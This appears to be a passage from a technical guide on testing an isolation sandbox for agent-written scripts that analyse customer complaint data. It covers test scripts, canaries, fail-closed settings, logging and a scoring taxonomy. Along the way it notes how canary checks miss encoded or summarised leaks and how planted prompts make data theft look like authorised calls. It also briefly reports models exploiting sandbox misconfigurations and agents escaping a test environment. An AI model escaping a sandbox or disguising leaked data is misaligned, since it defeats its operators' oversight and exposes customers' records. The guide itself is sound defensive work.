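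Better incident data could settle much of the disagreement. For each incident, investigators would need to record the isolation layer and its version, how the data got out, and whether a stronger boundary or a narrower permission would have stopped it. They would also need to know how many scripts ran under each layer, since ten escapes in a billion container runs would be a better record than two in a million microVM runs. If most leaks from fully updated containers came through permitted connections, a small team should narrow its scripts' permissions first. If kernel escapes caused a large share, the team should pay for the stronger boundary even if it has only its own records to protect.

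## Testing the sandbox before it sees real data

The support company can test the whole system on invented records before it copies any real ones to the machine. The invented snapshot should match the real one in size, columns and file layout, and should include a few very long complaints because they affect memory use. The trusted job can generate it from summary figures, such as the number of complaints per product. Editing real complaints instead could leave names in them.

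In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) describe 51 small Python tests they wrote for systems that run untrusted code. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems that uses gVisor and blocks outside network traffic. The tests confirmed that scripts couldn't reach the internet, but also showed that scripts could read keys and network addresses in environment variables. The developers then had to review whether scripts needed those variables.

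### Eight harmless tests

The support company can start with one test for each main control.

| Control | What the test script does | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only data | Tries to change, create and delete files in the snapshot | "Read-only file system" each time | The snapshot's hash changes |
| Hidden files | Tries to open a decoy file outside the snapshot | The file doesn't exist | The decoy's text appears in the output |
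| No name lookup | Looks up a new name under a test domain the company owns | An error | The domain's name server receives a request |
| Time limit | Starts a child process, then both sleep for 120 seconds | The runner stops both at 90 seconds | Either is still running at 95 seconds |
| Memory limit | Fills 5 GB of memory | The kernel kills the script at 4 GB | The script finishes, or other scripts slow down |
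| Process limit | Starts 100 children that only sleep | An error before the 65th process | All 100 start |
| Output cap | Prints until the timer stops it | At most 4,000 bytes and a notice that the runner cut the output | The runner's memory grows, or the agent receives more |
| Clean start | Leaves a file and a background process for a second script to find | The second script finds neither | Either is still there |

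The first test needs only a few lines:

```python
import os

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print(name, "ALLOWED")
    except OSError as e:
        print(name, "blocked:", e.strerror)

attempt("change", lambda: open("/sandbox/data/tickets.parquet", "r+b"))
attempt("create", lambda: open("/sandbox/data/new.txt", "w"))
attempt("delete", lambda: os.remove("/sandbox/data/spare.txt"))
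```

If a test write fails with "Permission denied", ordinary file permissions stopped the script, and the mount itself may still be writable. The company should give the script's account permission to change the files beforehand, so that only the read-only mount can block the write.

When a forbidden action fails with "No such file or directory", the path in the test is probably wrong. The test script would still print "blocked", which a careless reader would count as a pass. The company should therefore run every test once without the sandbox, on a disposable machine, and check that each forbidden action succeeds there. When Rabin and colleagues ran their network tests directly on a research laptop, all of them got through, which shows that the tests worked and the laptop had no protection.

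The memory test can also pass or fail for the wrong reason. In Python, `bytes(5_000_000_000)` may only reserve addresses, because the kernel supplies memory only when a program first writes to it. By contrast, `b"x" * 5_000_000_000` writes to the memory and so reaches the limit.

One control can hide a fault in another. If the sandbox has network access by mistake, the firewall around the machine still blocks the test script's network lookup, and the test passes. On the test machine, the company should turn off the firewall and check that the sandbox blocks the lookup by itself. It should then turn the firewall back on, allow network access in the sandbox, and check that the firewall blocks the lookup.

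Rabin and colleagues avoided damage by replacing dangerous actions with safe stand-ins. For example, they checked whether a script had permission to delete a file, but didn't delete it. They acknowledge that a stand-in only indicates what the real action would do. The support company can perform the real action because its records are invented and it can rebuild the machine.

### Measuring how many honest scripts the limits kill

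A sandbox that stopped every script would pass most of these tests, so the company also has to run useful scripts. Invented data helps because the company knows the right answers. If the trusted job creates exactly 180,000 customers who write in twice, a script that counts them should print 180,000.

Suppose the company has 300 scripts that agents wrote for analysts' questions. It first runs them with very generous limits of 10 minutes and 16 GB, and 288 give the right answer. The other 12 have bugs that no limit could fix, so the company leaves them out. It then runs the 288 correct scripts under the normal limits of 90 seconds and 4 GB:

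- 279 give the same answer as before.
- The kernel kills six for using too much memory.
- The runner stops three for taking too long.

The false-kill rate is 9/288, or 3.1 percent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.7 and 5.8 percent.

A rate of 3.1 percent affects most sessions. If an agent runs 40 correct scripts in a session and the kills are independent, the chance that the limits kill at least one is

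1 − (1 − 0.031)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.72

The company reruns the nine scripts with 5 GB, and five of the six memory failures now succeed. That leaves four kills in 288, or 1.4 percent, but running two scripts at once now requires 2 GB more memory. The three slow scripts read the complaint text without using it, so the company keeps the 90-second limit and tells the agent to select only the columns it needs.

Even if the limits killed none of 300 correct scripts in a test, they could still kill as many as about 1 percent of correct scripts in use, or two in a full session of 200.

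Terminal-Bench's developers used the same approach for version 4.0, running the tasks with far more resources than needed and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. The limits found this way depend heavily on the work. When Anthropic tested 227 programming problems from another benchmark, SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 percentage points, much less than removing the limits did on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

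Scripts close to a limit may pass or fail depending on how busy the system is. Anthropic recommends running benchmarks at several times and on several days, and the company should do the same with its honest scripts.

### Canary records

A *canary* is an invented value that has no legitimate reason to appear anywhere else. If it turns up in an output, a log or a message to an outside service, the data around it has probably leaked. The company can place a different canary in each location it wants to watch:

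- Invented customers in the snapshot, with their own customer codes and unusual phrases in their complaints
- A decoy file outside the snapshot
- A false password in the runner's own settings

The seriousness of a leak depends on where the leaked item was planted. An agent that prints sample rows may include an invented customer by chance, which shows only that records are reaching the model provider. A legitimate script cannot print the decoy file or the false password, so if either appears in an output, the sandbox has failed.

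Anthropic used a canary after its internal test with a malicious prompt. Staff had shared the working prompt in a Slack thread, and someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff added the canary to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Canaries are good at catching bulk copying and poor at catching small leaks. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,000,000 records are canaries. If a script leaks *m* records at random, the chance that at least one is a canary is

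1 − (1 − 0.001)*ᵐ*

A full output of 250 customer codes would contain a canary only 22 percent of the time, rising to 92 percent for the 2,500 codes that fit into a session's 40,000 bytes. A script that looks up one particular customer would never trigger an alarm.

More canary records would catch more leaks but distort the answers. Two thousand invented customers barely change a total of two million, but two invented battery burns would matter a lot in a count of twelve. The company should give canaries only common faults and subtract them from any figure they could noticeably change.

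A lack of alarms doesn't show that nothing leaked, because a script can disguise a canary just as it can disguise an account number. The company can search for common encodings, but even Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, can encode the same text in three ways, depending on where the text begins in the data. A summary, such as a count of customers who mention cancer, gets past every search of this kind because it contains no canary.

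### Failing closed and failing open

By default, Claude Code *fails open*, meaning that it carries on without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Anthropic's documentation still described this default in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code *fail closed*, so it won't start without its sandbox.

That setting doesn't stop Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox with the user's approval. An administrator can prevent this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Developers can still add programs to a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox, and according to the documentation, administrators can't lock that list.

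A sandbox can also start with a part missing. On Linux, the seccomp filter in Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and without it the sandbox doesn't block Unix sockets. Checking only that the sandbox is running wouldn't reveal this.

The support company could easily run into such a fault. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs. If the company upgraded its server and the runner failed open, scripts would run without a sandbox, and their answers would look the same as before.

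The absence of a warning doesn't prove that the sandbox works either. In *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reports that the warning disappeared after he restarted his terminal program. He then asked the agent to write a file outside the project folder and chose to run the command in the sandbox. The write succeeded. This is one user's report, and the cause is unclear, but he found the problem with a test that took a few seconds.

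The company should test its own runner by breaking one part at a time:

1. Rename the bubblewrap program.
2. Delete the seccomp filter.
3. Turn off the memory limit for the runner's control group.
4. Mount the snapshot with write access.
5. Fill the disk that holds the logs.

In every case, the runner should refuse to start the script. The last case is the hardest to accept, because a full disk then leaves analysts without answers, but nobody can investigate a script that ran without a log. The company can reduce these interruptions by setting up a warning for when the disk is nearly full.

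### What to log and who can see it

For each script, the runner should record the analyst, the session, the script's text, the snapshot's date, the versions of the sandbox and its settings, any limit the script reached, and the output's size. It should also keep the output itself, since the size alone can't show whether the script printed a table of counts or 250 customer codes.

These logs can be as sensitive as the snapshot. An analyst may ask about a customer by name, and the agent then puts the name into the script. Outputs and error messages may quote complaints. If the company deletes each snapshot after a month but keeps its logs for five years, it also keeps the complaints quoted in them for five years, even if a customer has asked it to delete them.

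The company can split the log in two. The security team gets run times, sizes, limits and canary alerts. The scripts and outputs go into an encrypted store that has its own deletion date and that staff open only for investigations.

Isolation makes live monitoring harder, as companies found with Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic advises developers of similar products to plan early for questions about monitoring. The support company's runner is outside the sandbox, so it can send each log entry to the security team's systems as soon as a script ends.

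Even a complete log of a leak can look harmless. Anthropic warns that when planted text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The company running the scripts should therefore test the alarm as well as the log. It can print a canary on purpose and time how long a person takes to notice and stop the session.

### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

A scoring scheme published in March 2026, georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

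- 0: nothing enforces the rule.
- 1: the script can ignore or avoid the rule.
- 2: a separate program enforces the rule, but the operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4: the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

Under the scoring rules in SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the support company's system on its own machine would score roughly as follows.

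| Layer | In the support company's system | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | Bubblewrap with seccomp and Landlock | 3 |
| Resource limits | Control groups | 3 |
| Files | Only the snapshot, scratch space and Python visible | 3 |
| Network | None, but the shared kernel enforces this | 3 |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox | 4 |
| Actions | No rules on how scripts use the data they may read | Not covered |
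| Logging | Every script and output | 2 |

The scheme treats data theft as fully addressed if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. The support company easily meets that standard, yet its scripts can still send 40,000 bytes of customer records to the model provider in every session. None of the seven layers covers the output that the runner deliberately returns to the agent, which is the main way data leaves this kind of system.

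The scores also don't show who is protected from whom. A microVM and a confidential virtual machine both get the highest score for compute isolation, although only the second is meant to protect the records from the machine's operator. Patching doesn't affect the score, so a microVM that nobody has updated for a year still gets a 4.

For a product with optional protections, the published score reflects the strongest configuration. Claude Code scores 3 for compute isolation, even though an installation with default settings may run commands without a sandbox. To score a combination of products, the scheme takes the highest strength at each layer. This assumes the products don't interfere with each other, but some do. For example, gVisor silently removes AppArmor settings.

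In the TechRadar opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, says that most published scores come from documentation. He adds that the scheme doesn't measure how quickly an anomaly reaches a person or what happens after a sandbox fails. He still finds it useful because it turns "sandboxed" into specific claims that a buyer can ask a vendor to prove.

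The taxonomy includes a program, ast-probe, that tests a sandbox from the inside and calculates the sandbox's scores. It is a quick way to notice that a setting has changed, but it can misclassify some virtual machines as ordinary processes and score them 0, and it can't detect logging outside the sandbox. The support company could run it alongside the eight tests, first on invented data, as it should with any outside program it hasn't reviewed.

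### When to test again

A test result applies only to the versions and settings the company tested. In April 2026, Claude Code gained a setting that blocks particular domains, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026) reports that a new setting, `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, followed in July. Tests written before July couldn't have checked how that setting was configured.

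Terminal-Bench requires running everything again after a change to the agent's environment, regrading the saved results after a change to the scoring, and neither after a change to the documentation. The support company can use a similar rule.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Kernel, sandbox software or settings | All eight tests, the deliberate breakages and the honest scripts |
| Python or its data libraries | Time, memory and process tests, and the honest scripts |
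| Time or memory limits | The test of that limit, and the honest scripts |
| New column or directory in the snapshot | Read and write tests, canary searches and the honest scripts |
| Logging or alert rules | The printed canary, timed until a person responds |
| New model | All eight tests, and honest scripts that the new model has written |

A new model needs its own tests because it writes different scripts and may find faults that its predecessor missed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models reliably exploit known sandbox misconfigurations. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

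Settings can also change without anyone planning it, for example when an administrator relaxes a rule to fix an urgent problem and forgets to restore it. The read, write and name-lookup tests take only a few seconds, so the runner can repeat them whenever the server starts and before the first script of each day. If any test fails, the runner should accept no scripts until someone has found the cause.
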